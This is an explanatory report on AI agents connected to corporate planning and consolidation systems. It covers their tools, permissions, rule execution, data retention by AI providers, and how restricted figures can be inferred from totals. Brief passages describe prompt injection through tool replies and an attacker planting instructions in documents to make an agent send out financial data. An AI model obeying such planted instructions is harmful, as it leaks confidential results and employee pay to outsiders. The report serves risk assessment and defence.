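# AI agents in corporate planning and consolidation systems: risks of reading financial data, loading data and running rules

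## What is a planning and consolidation system, and how does an AI agent connect to one?

An enterprise performance management (EPM) system, or planning system for short, is software that stores and calculates a company's budgets, forecasts and consolidated results. Since 2025, vendors and independent developers have connected AI agents to these systems. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling operations over several steps. A finance team can now give an agent part of its month-end work in one sentence. *Oracle EPM Cloud MCP Server*, Mamadjanov's guide to a connector he built independently of Oracle to link Oracle's planning system to Anthropic's assistant Claude, gives the example "Roll the current month forward from Mar to Apr".

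Mamadjanov also describes a longer month-end sequence. The agent reads the system's current month, which is March, then starts a calculation that adds up the data and keeps checking until it has finished. It pulls revenue, cost of goods sold and net income for validation, changes the current month to April, and reads the setting back to confirm the change. The sequence covers only part of a month-end close, though Mamadjanov says it is exactly what a finance team does by hand each month. It doesn't load data, remove sales between group companies or lock anything, and consolidation appears only on his list of future additions. Even so, it changes a system that other people's reports draw on.

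### What the system holds

A company records its sales in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, not in the planning system. SAP's *What is enterprise performance management (EPM)?* explains that an ERP system tracks day-to-day activity such as sales and expenses. The ERP system also contains the general ledger, which Planful's *Enterprise Performance Management vs. Enterprise Resource Planning* describes as a summary of the detail from purchasing, accounts payable and accounts receivable. A planning system typically takes in ledger totals by account, company and month, but not individual invoices. It also holds figures that are not in the ledger, namely next year's budget, earlier drafts of it, and forecasts that rest partly on outside assumptions such as market trends.

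This difference affects how a company can repair a mistake. If someone overwrites March's actual revenue, the finance team can reload it from the ledger. A budget draft isn't in the ledger, so the team needs a backup or an earlier export to restore it.

The figures are stored in a cube, where each cell is identified by several labels. Each kind of label is a dimension, and each label within it is a member, so March is a member of the period dimension. Oracle's *Managing Dimensions in Planning* lists seven required dimensions (account, entity, scenario, version, period, years and currency), and customers can add up to 13 of their own. An entity is a company or department. According to Oracle's *Multidimensional Calculation Concepts*, a person or program must name one member from every dimension to point to one figure. Members also form hierarchies. Months add up to quarters and quarters to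 the year, so changing one month's figure changes the totals above it.

Scenario and version are the dimensions that need the most care. In Oracle's tutorial on budget versions, the scenario describes the type of data, such as actual, budget or forecast, and the version describes one possible state of it. A budget might have the versions Draft 1, Draft 2 and Final. The same company, account and month can therefore have half a dozen cells with believable numbers, and only the scenario and version labels distinguish last month's results from an abandoned draft.

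People can type figures into forms, but two other mechanisms fill cells in bulk. The first is the data load, which brings figures from a file or feed into the cube. Oracle's *Running Data Rules in Data Management* describes a load that goes through a staging table and then into the cube in a mode the caller chooses. Replacing clears the existing data for the chosen scenario, version, year, period and entity before writing the new data. Merging overwrites only the cells for which the file has a figure, and adding adds the new figure to the old one. If a cell holds 45 and the file also contains 45 for that cell, replacing or merging leaves 45 and adding produces 90.

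The other is the business rule, a stored calculation that reads many cells and writes many others when someone runs it. A rule might spread a region's sales target over the departments below it. Running a rule usually changes the data in the cube rather than only returning an answer.

Two settings control which month people work on. The first is the current period, which Oracle sets with a substitution variable. *About Substitution Variables* describes this as a global placeholder. Forms and report scripts refer to the variable instead of "March", so an administrator can change the month once for all of them. The second is a period lock, which protects figures from change. *Locking and Unlocking Entities* explains that in Oracle's consolidation product, a data load skips a locked entity, and nobody can post a journal to it, edit it in a form or run a consolidation on it. Only a Service Administrator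 or a Power User can apply the lock, and they must lock January before February.

Moving the current period from March to April only changes which month the placeholder points to. March stays open to changes until someone locks it. The current period and the lock are easy to confuse because both are month-end settings.

### Consolidation, with a small example

Consolidation combines the accounts of a group's companies into one set. Oracle's *Advanced Consolidation Overview* quotes the definition in the international accounting standard IFRS 10, under which the parent and its subsidiaries appear "as those of a single economic entity". The software gets there in several steps:

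1. It translates each company's figures into the parent's currency, with an average exchange rate for flows such as revenue and the closing rate for balances such as cash.
2. It multiplies the result by the consolidation percentage set for that company.
3. It posts eliminations, which are entries that remove dealings between members of the group.
4. It adds what remains into the parent's total.

Take a group with two subsidiaries, A and B. The parent owns both outright, all three use the same currency, and the parent has no sales of its own, so the first two steps change nothing. In March, A has revenue of 60, all from outside customers. B has revenue of 45, of which 5 is sales to A. The two revenue figures add up to 105, but 5 of that only moved from one pocket of the group to another. Consolidated revenue is

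60 + 45 − 5 = 100.

Adding up sales to outside customers gives the same answer, since they bought 60 from A and 40 from B. The elimination also has to remove the other side of the entry, which is the purchase of 5 from B recorded in A's books. Planful, a planning software vendor, builds its elimination sets from the matching accounts on each side of such a transaction.

The software can eliminate the 5 only if B's data identifies it as a sale to A. Without that label, the group reports 105, and nothing about the number itself looks wrong.

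### From a sentence to a system call

A language model alone produces only text, so it needs tools to act on a planning system. Oracle's *How to Use EPM Assistants with AI Agent Studio* defines tools as "API-based operations agents can execute". An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a system accepts from other programs. Tools can include "export data" and "run rule". A write action is any tool call that changes figures, structure, settings or the current period, including running a business rule. Five of the seven tools in Mamadjanov's connector only read. The other two write, one by running a rule and the other by changing a substitution variable.

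The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI application find and call another system's tools. Oracle's *Essbase MCP Server* notes that Anthropic originally developed it. A company that wants three assistants to reach its planning system now needs only one MCP server on the system's side, instead of the three separate integrations it needed before MCP spread. The server is a program that lists the available tools and accepts calls to them.

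Suppose a user of Mamadjanov's connector types "Run the Agg_AllData business rule". The request then travels as follows:

1. Claude's desktop application already has the list of tools from the MCP server, with a description of each. The model matches the sentence to the rule-running tool and produces a structured call that contains the tool's name and the rule's name.
2. The application hands the call to the MCP server, in this case a small program on the user's own computer.
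3. The server turns the call into a web request to Oracle's API and attaches the username and password from its settings.
4. Oracle's system checks that this login may launch the rule, and starts it as a job.
5. The agent asks for the job's status until the job has completed or failed, and the model then writes a reply to the user.

Oracle's *Rules* documents the request in the third step. The request contains the exact name of the rule and, optionally, values for the rule's prompts, such as the scenario, version and entity in Oracle's sample. If the request omits the prompt values, the rule runs with the defaults its designer stored.

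Oracle's planning system receives a rule name and perhaps a few values, in the same form that an administrator's script would send. It doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't compare the call with what the user meant. Oracle's sample reply to a data load gives only a job number (2019), a status ("RUNNING") and the login that started the job ("admin"). A later status of "SUCCESS" shows that the job has finished, but not whether it was the right job on the right scenario.

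That login may not belong to the person who typed the sentence. It may instead be a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. Often everyone who uses the program shares it. Oracle offers both designs for Essbase, its cube database. According to Oracle's *The Built-In Essbase MCP Server*, the server inside the product calls tools as the signed-in user, while a separate server that customers install reaches the data through one configured account for all users.

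Tool replies also allow prompt injection, because they go back into the model that picks the next call. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

### Three arrangements

**An assistant inside the vendor's product.** The planning vendor supplies the agent, and users work with it on the vendor's own screens. In December 2025 Anaplan (2025) announced a set of agents for particular roles, including a Finance Analyst that "automates month-end processes". It said the agents can analyse data, write reports and carry out approved changes. Oracle advertises a feature that lets business users generate consolidation rules from ordinary language. Customers can also build their own agents in Oracle's environment. Oracle's *Fusion AI Agents Integration for Cloud EPM*, from the April 2026 release, introduced templates for agents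 that retrieve data and trigger actions. For now, such an agent works within a single business process, and Oracle's consolidation product is not on the supported list.

**An outside assistant can connect through MCP.** The user works in Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and the assistant gets what it needs from the planning system. Much of the change in 2026 involved this type of connection. OneStream, a maker of planning and consolidation software, had previously offered only agents that ran on its own platform. In May 2026, CFO Dive reported that the company was opening its system to ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot through MCP, because a growing number of customers had already chosen one of those assistants. Andrew Shea, an engineer at OneStream, called MCP a "USB plug for AI systems to talk to one another". Workday's *Adaptive Planning MCP Server* (2026) gave 23 October 2026 as the production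 date for a similar server, with limited availability, and suggested that customers use it to combine planning data with outside operational or market data. IBM's *TM1 server tools* documents an MCP address for IBM's planning product. Some connections of this type, such as Mamadjanov's, do not come from the vendor.

**An assistant working on an exported spreadsheet** needs no connection to the planning system. Someone saves a report from the system as a file and gives it to the assistant. The assistant can misread or alter the copy, but it cannot change the cube unless a person loads the result back. The copy also doesn't update after it is exported, which Oracle uses as a selling point when it contrasts live Essbase data with "a stale export". This arrangement can be hard to recognise, because a workbook linked to the live cube may look the same on screen. Oracle's Smart View add-in links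 Excel to planning data in this way, and Oracle's guidance on locks counts Smart View among the routes for entering data.

It is hard to say how many companies use any of these. Gartner (2025) surveyed 183 chief financial officers and senior finance leaders in May and June 2025, and 59% reported using AI in their finance function, compared with 58% in 2024 and 37% in 2023. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, so the share with an agent connected to a planning system must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller. Gartner (2026) surveyed 314 organisations in September and October 2025 and found that finance leaders strongly intended to invest in AI agents "despite early adoption". Both surveys predate the OneStream and Workday connections.

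## What can a connected agent read and change, and under whose authority?

How much an agent can change in a planning system depends first on the tools the connection offers. Mamadjanov's connector for Oracle's planning system has seven tools. Glama's *Anaplan MCP* documents an unofficial server for Anaplan with 70, one of which deletes whole models, which in Anaplan are planning applications with their own data and formulas. The number of tools alone is a poor guide to how much an agent can change, because 37 of those 70 only look things up. Sorting tools by the harm a wrong call could do is more useful.

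### Five classes of tools

A wrong read may give someone a wrong answer or send figures to the wrong place, but it changes nothing in the cube. If the agent writes a single wrong value, it affects one known cell, and anyone who knows the old number can type it back.

Loading data or running stored logic, such as a business rule, is harder to undo. The call names a file or rule, and its contents determine how many cells change. A change to structure or period affects everyone who uses the system. Deleting a dimension member removes its cells, and changing the current month setting redirects every form that uses the current-month placeholder. Administration covers users, permissions and whole applications, so a mistake can lock people out, show them figures they shouldn't see, or delete an application and its data.

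The table sorts real tools into these classes. The tools come from Mamadjanov's connector, the unofficial Anaplan server, the Essbase server that Oracle's customers install themselves, and two of IBM's tool lists (the server tools and the *TM1 cube tools*).

| Class | Mamadjanov (Oracle EPM) | Glama (Anaplan) | Oracle (installable Essbase server) | IBM (TM1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | `export_data_slice` | `read_cells`, `run_export` | `essbase_query`, `essbase_export_data` | `execute_mdx_and_get_view` |
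| Write single values | none | `write_cells` | none | none |
| Load or run stored logic | `run_business_rule` | `run_import`, `run_process` | `essbase_load_data`, `essbase_run_calculation` | `execute_tm1_processes_asynchronously`, `publish_sandbox` |
| Change structure or period | `update_substitution_variable` | `delete_list_items`, `set_currentperiod` | `essbase_edit_outline`, `essbase_manage_variables` | `create_tm1_cube`, `update_tm1_process` |
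| Administer | none | `close_model`, `bulk_delete_models` | `essbase_manage_users`, `essbase_manage_filters` | `delete_tm1_cube` |

Only the Anaplan server has a tool for writing individual cells. With the other three, an agent must correct even a single number through a load, a rule or another method built for bulk changes.

A tool's name or a vendor's grouping can also hide the tool's class. Glama puts `delete_list_items` among the tools that "modify data", but an Anaplan list is a dimension, so deleting from it changes the structure. Oracle's installable server groups several operations into one tool. Oracle's example is `essbase_manage_application`, which can list, get, create or delete applications depending on one parameter. Someone who approves that tool by name so that an agent can list applications also approves deletion.

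Tools can do more in combination than each does alone. The Anaplan server's bulk deletion works only on closed models, but the same server has a tool that closes them, so an agent could close a model and then delete it. The agent would have no way to rebuild the model, because the public Anaplan interface can't define formulas or build a model's structure from scratch.

IBM's lists contain a similar pair of tools, one that rewrites a stored process and one that runs it. An agent with both can write cells, even though neither list has a tool for writing a cell.

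Some connections let an agent check what a rule does before running it. An IBM tool returns a process's script and default values, and Oracle's installable server can retrieve a calculation script. Mamadjanov's connector has no equivalent, so the agent has to rely on a rule's name, such as "Agg_AllData", to describe the contents accurately.

### A month-end sequence with no stopping condition

Mamadjanov's six-step month-end sequence doesn't specify any result that should stop the agent. The job-status tool can report that the rule ended in an error, but the sequence has no instruction for that case. The validation step exports revenue, cost of goods sold and net income, but provides no expected figure, tolerance or last month's number to compare them with. The final step reads back the current-month variable, which confirms that it is now set to April but doesn't check March's figures.

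If company B's March data never arrives, the aggregation still finishes normally, because adding up incomplete data isn't an error. The export then returns consolidated revenue of 60 for the group instead of 100. A person who closes the books every month would stop here, because they know roughly what revenue should be. The model might stop too if an earlier message mentioned the usual figure, but the sequence doesn't include it. An agent that follows the sequence as written changes the month to April even though the March data is incomplete.

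The guide also describes a mock mode, which returns sample data so that people can try the connector without a planning system. To switch to a live system, users add a web address, a username, a password and two other settings to a configuration file. The tools stay the same, so the connector doesn't become read-only when it reaches real figures.

### Which official products can write?

Several vendors have added write actions to their own products. Oracle says that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude Code can use the endpoint built into the Essbase server to edit outlines (the dimensions and members of a cube), run calculations and administer applications. Oracle's *Modernize and deploy it your way* describes the endpoint as a managed capability of the 26.1 release on Oracle's cloud marketplace.

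IBM's cube tools can even create and delete cubes. They also manage sandboxes, separate working copies where users try out changes. An agent can create a sandbox, discard its changes, or publish them to the base data that everyone else reads. IBM's server tools can create, rewrite, run and permanently delete stored processes.

What an agent can read and change in Oracle's cloud planning products depends partly on what the customer builds. Oracle's agent templates, the EPM Assistants, are not configured for any particular company's application. Oracle's *Running and Validating AI Agents* tells customers to check, before they publish an agent, that it can retrieve data and "Execute actions using Cloud EPM REST APIs". The tools the customer chooses determine which actions the agent can take. The templates support Planning, FreeForm (for custom cubes) and Enterprise Profitability and Cost Management.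 Oracle's consolidation product has no template, but Oracle's *New REST APIs to Support Agentic AI Interaction* lists it among the products whose interfaces now help agents export large datasets.

Oracle has also embedded an agent in its profitability software. *What's New in Oracle EPCM*, a guide to the August 2026 update by the consultancy Perficient, says users can ask the agent to adjust a model, edit a business rule or run a calculation from the screen they are working in. Editing a rule has the most far-reaching effect of the three, because every later run uses the edited version.

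Oracle's *Budget Adjustment Assistant* page describes a much narrower agent. It works on control budgets, which Oracle's financial system uses to check spending, and can increase or reduce them or transfer amounts between accounts and periods. The user must have created the control budget, be its named manager or have data access to it. The assistant has no documented tool for changing structure or running an arbitrary rule, so a mistaken adjustment should be easier to trace than a mistaken data load.

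Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Anaplan Announces AI-Driven Applications to Advance Enterprise Decision-Making* describes CoModeler, one of Anaplan's own agents, which creates and extends planning models. The unofficial server can't do this. Cube, a planning software company, lets assistants write figures into a scenario, fill planning tables and create new scenarios if the user has permission to write through MCP.

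It is unclear from Workday's documents whether its Adaptive Planning server permits writes. Workday describes agents that explore sheets, versions and dimensions and use the data for reports and variance analysis, which only involves reading. It also says that the available tools vary with the user's permissions, access rules and configuration, but it doesn't list the tools. Set-up requires a permission called "MCP-Basic", but the instructions don't explain what it includes. A customer with the limited release would need to check the tool list in their own system.

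The evidence on OneStream's set of connections and agents, the Agentic Finance Layer, points more clearly to reading, at least for the tools shown in May 2026. In OneStream's *Agentic Layer for Developers* (2026), a presenter opens seven OneStream tools inside Claude. They let the assistant search for and run existing reports and pull any slice of cube data, and the demonstration doesn't change any figures. OneStream's *SensibleAI Agents Admin Guide* (2026) also describes the Finance Analyst agent as a way to pull and analyse data. But a OneStream press release (2026) says that its MCP tools let agents "securely interact with OneStream data and workflows", which could include changing data.

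In the same release, OneStream also announced Developer Studio, which turns business rules into ordinary code files. A developer can edit these files with an AI coding assistant and then synchronise them back to OneStream. The assistant may never change a cell directly, but its edit to a rule can still alter every figure that the rule calculates afterwards.

### Identity, tools and data

A tool list shows what an agent could attempt, but whether a call succeeds depends on the agent's authority. For its built-in Essbase endpoint, Oracle breaks this authority down into the agent's identity, the tools visible to it, and the data it may access. The same breakdown works for the other products.

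For example, an analyst who may read sales only for the West region connects Claude to the built-in endpoint. She signs in through OAuth, which gives the assistant a temporary token instead of her password. The token lasts an hour by default. The endpoint then gives the assistant the tools that match an access profile. The default viewer profile is read-only, the analyst profile adds the ability to run things, and the admin profile adds tools for applications, users, security filters, files and jobs. When the assistant requests sales by product, Essbase applies the analyst's own filter and returns only West region sales.

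The installable server would send the same request through its one configured account, which is "admin" in Oracle's sample set-up. If a company copies that sample and shares the server, Essbase checks the admin account's access and can return every region. Essbase does not apply the analyst's filter, because the request does not identify her as the user.

Both routes offer profiles called viewer, analyst and admin, but a profile can't make up for a login with too much access. A viewer profile on a shared admin account prevents changes but still exposes everything the account can read. The name "analyst" may also mislead, because on the installable server this profile excludes deletions but allows the agent to execute jobs. A company that thinks of its analysts as readers could easily give their assistants a profile that can recalculate a cube.

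On the installable server, whoever starts the program chooses the profile. On the built-in endpoint, the profile is part of the web address, so the person who enters the address chooses it, and Oracle's set-up instructions don't mention a central cap. Essbase still refuses operations that the signed-in user isn't allowed to perform, but this does little to limit an administrator who connects with the admin profile, because their own permissions cover nearly everything.

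Unlike the built-in endpoint, the installable server requires a caller deleting something to supply a confirmation parameter that matches the resource's name. This should catch a call with a missing or mismatched name, but the model can fill in the parameter itself, so the check doesn't require a person's approval. Oracle describes the requirement only for deletions, so a data load or calculation can overwrite figures without it.

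The built-in endpoint's personal login is a better protection than a confirmation parameter because it limits every call, including reads, while the parameter helps only with the few calls that require it. But the login must be set up correctly. Oracle's instructions for connecting Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use a username and password to get a token. If a team enters a shared account's password, the endpoint treats that account as the signed-in user, and the team again shares one identity.

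Workday supports both personal sign-in and service accounts. In one configuration, for customers who also run Workday's main system, it tells administrators to create a service account for MCP requests, called an "integration system user", and map it to an Adaptive Planning account. Workday enforces permissions on every call either way, but with the integration user, the permissions belong to the service account rather than a person and are only as narrow as the administrator made them.

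### Is it enough to inherit the user's permissions?

Vendors often answer concerns about agents by pointing to the user's existing permissions. Cube says, "If you can't see it in Cube, the AI can't see it either." Oracle says that existing Essbase roles and filters "apply unchanged". OneStream tells customers that its gateway applies the same access policies whether a person uses the application or an agent, and IBM promises outputs that "follow existing permissions".

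Inherited permissions prevent a serious kind of failure. An employee who can't read another division's salaries can't get them from an assistant that uses their login, however they phrase the question. The same limit holds if someone else manipulates the assistant through text in a document. Administrators also don't have to maintain a separate set of rules for agents and keep it consistent with the rules for employees. At Cube, a change to someone's data access takes effect on their next MCP request.

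However, the system doesn't always indicate that it has withheld data. Oracle's *Define Permissions Using Security Filters* notes that when a query calculates a new member, Essbase treats cells the user can't access as missing. Suppose a user can read company A's revenue of 60 but not company B's 45. If the agent writes a query that adds the two, Essbase may return 60. The permission has worked, but the agent is wrong if it presents 60 as total revenue.

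A bigger problem is that people have more access than they use. A finance manager may have write access to forty departments but edit only three in a normal month. The other thirty-seven are protected mainly because the manager has no reason to open them. An agent with the same login can edit all forty, and may edit the wrong one because it misread a department's name. Oracle's guidance for Oracle Analytics Cloud, a separate reporting product, implies that inherited permissions are not enough to control what an agent reads either. Oracle warns that connecting an AI client "might inadvertently expose unintended data" and tells customers to make sure that MCP users only have access to data that can be shared with language models.

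Month-end work increases the agent's excess access because it requires powerful logins. According to the guide, a user of Mamadjanov's connector who gets a "forbidden" error "needs EPM admin or appropriate role". The connector then uses the same login for every later request, including simple questions that need only read access. It also can't use accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A company that requires this for staff would have to find an exempt account or build a different login method.

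When an agent connects through a shared account, there is no individual user whose permissions it could inherit. Everyone gets the account's access, and the planning system records the account's name instead of the person's. The unofficial Anaplan server does not accept a common username or certificate for remote connections because, Glama explains, this would put every session on one identity, "breaking per-user permissions and auditability". It still allows username and certificate logins when it runs on one person's own computer, where a single user is expected.

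### Rules that write where their users can't

In several planning systems, permission to edit a cell is separate from permission to run a rule that edits it. An agent can therefore run a rule to change figures that its user couldn't change by typing, without bypassing any security setting.

IBM's *TurboIntegrator security is assigned by administrator* gives the example of a user, U1, who can read a cube but not write to it. An administrator creates a stored process that writes a value to that cube and gives U1 "Read" access to the process. That access lets U1 run the process, which then writes the value. This works even if U1 has no access to the cube at all, because the process keeps the rights that the administrator gave it. U1 can't edit the process to change the value or its destination.

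Similarly, Essbase filters limit which cells a user can read or write, but Oracle states that users with calculate access "are not blocked by filters" and can affect every figure their calculations update. Oracle's support note *Essbase 21c* (2023) describes a customer case in which a user ran a calculation from Excel and Essbase calculated data for a member that the user's filter gave no access to.

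In Oracle's Planning product the answer depends on how someone designed the rule. Perficient explained in *Hyperion Planning Runtime Prompt Security* (2015) that after a user fills in a rule's prompts, Essbase runs the code with administrative privileges, whatever the user's own access to the members they chose. Oracle responded with a security setting for each prompt. Oracle's *About Runtime Prompts and Approvals Security* sets out the main options:

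- With "Approvals", the user needs write access to the member and must also own the approval unit, the part of the plan that goes through review together.
- With "Write", the user needs write access, and the approval status doesn't matter.
- With "Read", read access is sufficient, and again the approval status doesn't matter.

Even the strictest setting depends on the order of the prompts. According to Oracle's *Designing Secure Runtime Prompts*, a rule applies approvals security only if the designer gives the scenario and version prompts Write or Approvals security and places them before the entity prompt. These settings also check only the members selected in a prompt, so they don't check a member that the designer wrote into the script itself, such as "company B".

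This separation is useful when, for example, head office has costs of 12 to share between A and B by headcount, and A has 20 people and B has 10. A planner at A may need to run the allocation, which writes 8 to A and 4 to B, without having permission to edit B's figures by hand. The company allows this because it trusts the rule to make that one change correctly.

That trust depends partly on how people usually run rules. Perficient considered the administrative privileges typically harmless because a rule runs on the user's current point of view, meaning the company, scenario and other members selected on the screen, and users can usually reach only members they have access to. The security gap appeared when users could choose other members in a prompt. An agent that calls a rule through the API has no form open, so either the model supplies the members or the rule uses stored defaults.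 If the model sends "Budget" where the planner meant "Forecast", the rule can write 4 into B's budget under the planner's valid login.

The vendors' statement that existing permissions apply unchanged can be true but misleading, because those permissions include the right to run rules. Running a rule may let a user affect much more data than their cell access allows.

### Giving the agent less than its user has

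Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. For an agent, this usually means giving it less access than its user has.

Cube does this most directly. Its "Use MCP (Read Only)" and "Use MCP (Write)" permissions are separate, and even with write permission an agent can write figures only to scenarios the company has opened for AI. A finance manager may be able to edit last month's actuals while the assistant, using the same login, can't. If the customer has a Claude organisation account, an owner can also set restrictions in Claude for every member, allowing Cube's reading tools but blocking those that build or update dashboards.

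Oracle's Budget Adjustment Assistant applies the idea through roles. For users who aren't budget managers, Oracle describes a custom role with two main privileges, importing budget amounts and reviewing their impact. The accompanying data policy covers only control budgets that the user created. This takes more configuration than reusing a manager's role, but it matches the user's access to the job.

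A smaller scope can also improve the answers. OneStream advises administrators to connect only the cubes that users will query, because additional cubes enlarge the search space and may reduce accuracy. Oracle describes its profiles as a way to limit both privileges and the amount of material the model has to process.

Glama recommends a service account with limited workspace access instead of a personal admin account. This suits one person running the server on their own computer, because the weaker account limits what the agent can reach and nobody else's actions get mixed in. When several people use the server, it is better for each to have a personal login with a read-only or otherwise reduced tool list, which fits Glama's refusal to let remote users share a login.

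Rules need separate controls because a cell filter may not limit what they change. Oracle's planning products let administrators grant or deny permission to launch each rule. According to Oracle's *Types of Access Permissions*, if a user inherits "Launch" from one group and "No Launch" from another, "No Launch" overrides "Launch". An administrator can use this to block an agent's dedicated account from launching most rules. If the agent uses a person's login, the same setting would also stop that person from running the rule by hand, so the company would have to remove the rule-running tool from the agent's connection instead. For the rules that remain available, someone has to read the scripts to find out which cells the agent can change.

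## What can leak when an agent reads consolidated financial data?

A listed company's planning system holds its results for days or weeks before the company announces them, and early access would be useful to anyone who trades its shares. The system also holds forecasts, which become valuable when someone compares them with guidance, the revenue or profit that the company has told investors to expect.

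In November 2024 The Trade Desk, a digital advertising company, told investors to expect fourth-quarter revenue of at least $756 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has charged the company's former director of financial planning with insider trading. According to the SEC (2026), he received preliminary results in January that showed revenue of about $741 million. The shortfall was only 2%, but the company had never missed its guidance before, and its shares fell by more than 30% after it announced its results.

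Planning teams also build scenarios for decisions that management hasn't made yet. A scenario that adds another company's revenue from July reveals a possible acquisition, which would interest the target, rival bidders and anyone able to buy the target's shares first. One that cuts a factory's headcount to zero reveals a possible closure, which would interest the factory's workers, union and customers. An agent that lists the scenarios in a cube may return the name of an acquisition target without reading any figures.

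If a company budgets salaries person by person, the system also holds each employee's pay. Colleagues would be curious about these figures, and recruiters and competitors could use them to make job offers. Salaries can stay sensitive for years, long after the quarterly results have been made public.

### Where copies remain after one question

Suppose a finance manager asks an outside assistant, connected through MCP, "Will we meet our revenue guidance this quarter, and which company is behind?" The agent exports revenue by company and month, compares the total with the guidance and answers in two sentences. Copies of the figures can then remain in five places outside the cube:

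1. The agent's working context is the text that the model receives at each step. It contains the whole export, although the answer mentions only a few figures, and the model usually receives it again when the manager asks a follow-up question.
2. The AI provider may keep the request and the reply in its logs.
3. The manager's account has a chat history with her question and the answer.
4. The manager may turn the answer into a document. If she saves a slide in a shared folder, colleagues can read company B's revenue there even if the planning system would refuse to show it to them.
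5. The agent may pass some of the information to the next tool it calls, such as a web search.

Microsoft's 2024 documentation for Copilot, the assistant in its Office software, includes an example of a web search. A user writes that their company is considering buying Fabrikam, an invented business, and asks for a summary of public information about it. Copilot sends two queries to Bing, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". The mention of an acquisition stays inside Microsoft 365, but the target's name goes to a service with different data-handling terms.

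Microsoft removes the user's and the company's identifiers from these queries, so Bing can't easily tell who is interested in Fabrikam. But a specialist data service that requires a company login would receive Fabrikam's name together with the customer's identity. The user may not have typed the name, because Copilot can also base its queries on the company's Microsoft 365 data. An attacker who plants instructions in a document could try to make an agent send much more than these ordinary searches do.

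### How long do the copies stay?

Business terms are fairly clear about whether a provider can train its models on a customer's figures. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. OpenAI has had a similar rule for its API since March 2023, and it doesn't train on ChatGPT Business or Enterprise content by default.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users of personal accounts (Free, Pro and Max) can allow Anthropic to use their chats to improve Claude. An employee who pastes an exported report into such an account may have given that permission when the employer would have refused it.

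Storage periods are more complicated, because they depend on the product, the model and sometimes the feature. The table shows the main periods for business customers. Most of the Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Copy | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| API requests and replies | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| Saved chats in business products | Until the user deletes them or the company's own limit expires | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise owners can set a limit of 90 days or more |
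| Content that raises safety concerns | Up to 2 years if Anthropic's safety systems flag it | Longer than 30 days if the law or protection from harm requires it |

If a provider keeps logs for 30 days, they can hold a company's results for the whole period in which those results are worth stealing. The Trade Desk's planning director allegedly received preliminary results 22 days before one announcement and 23 days before another. A log from the day he received them could still have held the figures when the company published them.

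Copies of the financial data an agent reads can be kept for years. If an employee gives Claude a thumbs-down for a wrong revenue figure, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' own machines are kept for six years unless the company sets a shorter limit. Companies can retrieve these transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files in a shared project remain until someone deletes them or a company policy removes them.

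Companies with strict secrecy requirements can ask for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after answering. Anthropic doesn't offer this for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and replies for 30 days because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. By default, its staff cannot read them. A small group of reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

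Even with an older model, Anthropic's zero-retention agreement doesn't cover planning data sent through Claude for Excel or the API's MCP connector. The API doesn't block the connector for customers with such an agreement, so a finance team could use it to connect its planning system and lose zero retention for that data without seeing an error.

OpenAI, by contrast, said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer zero retention to eligible API customers while automated systems look for misuse across related requests. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can withdraw particular models from the arrangement after written notice. OpenAI also points out that an outside MCP server follows its own retention policy, whatever the customer has agreed with OpenAI.

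A supplier's staff can misuse its copy of unreleased financial data, and hackers can steal it. The SEC (2025) charged two former employees of a company that helps clients make public filings, alleging that they traded on the clients' unreleased earnings and mergers. The SEC (2021) also accused hackers of breaking into two such companies to get earnings before publication. Neither case involved an AI provider, but a provider with many listed customers would hold similar material for as long as it kept their requests.

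An assistant inside a planning or office product may also send data to another company's model. Oracle (2025) reserves the right to process customer content with third-party models on third-party infrastructure. Mathew (2025), in *Oracle AI for Fusion Applications Questions and Answers*, says that the platform doesn't keep customers' information or train models on it. According to the same document, Oracle's agents reach OpenAI models through endpoints in the United States for customers in Toronto, Tokyo and Sydney, and through endpoints in Europe for customers in Mumbai.

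Oracle, by contrast, says in an undated blog post that its Fusion applications send no data to a model provider. The 2025 documents don't make clear who operates each endpoint, so a customer should ask for the current list of companies that process its data. Microsoft turns on Anthropic models by default in its Office apps for customers in the EU, the UK and four neighbouring countries if their accounts were created after 25 March 2026.

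A company needs to know these terms before it can follow Oracle's advice to limit MCP users to data that can be shared with language models. For example, a finance chief may be allowed to see an acquisition scenario that the company's agreement with the target forbids sending to an outside supplier. The planning system checks whether she may read the scenario, but someone has to decide separately whether the AI provider may process it.

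### Working out forbidden details from permitted totals

Blocking a figure doesn't keep it secret if users can calculate it from figures they are allowed to read. Suppose a planner may see total pay for a group but not for one person. Annual pay for a department of five is 610,000, and the total without the department's manager is 470,000. The manager therefore earns

610,000 − 470,000 = 140,000.

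The planner never opened a restricted cell. The second total might be an ordinary subtotal for non-managerial staff, or the department's budget in a later draft after the manager had left. The same calculation works on consolidated results. In the earlier example of a group with two subsidiaries, someone who can read consolidated revenue of 100 and A's outside sales of 60 can work out that B sold 40 to outside customers.

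People could always work out a colleague's salary by hand, but they had to find two pay totals in different reports, notice that the groups differed by one person, and subtract. An agent can export totals from several hierarchies and compare them in minutes. It may also reveal a salary without being asked for one. If a manager asks why the pay budget fell between two drafts, the most precise answer may be that someone earning 140,000 left. The planning system's permissions don't prevent the agent from giving that answer, so whether current agents would withhold it needs testing.

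A minimum group size is one defence. If the system refuses totals for fewer than five people, it blocks requests for both the manager's pay and the total for her four colleagues. But in a department of twelve, subtracting the total for the other eleven people from the department total still reveals the manager's pay.

A stricter system could refuse any total that differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. Three totals can get round that rule as well. Suppose the manager also belongs to a project team with four people from another department, and the planner can read these totals:

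- The manager and her four department colleagues earn 610,000.
- The manager and the other four project members earn 570,000.
- The eight colleagues without the manager earn 900,000.

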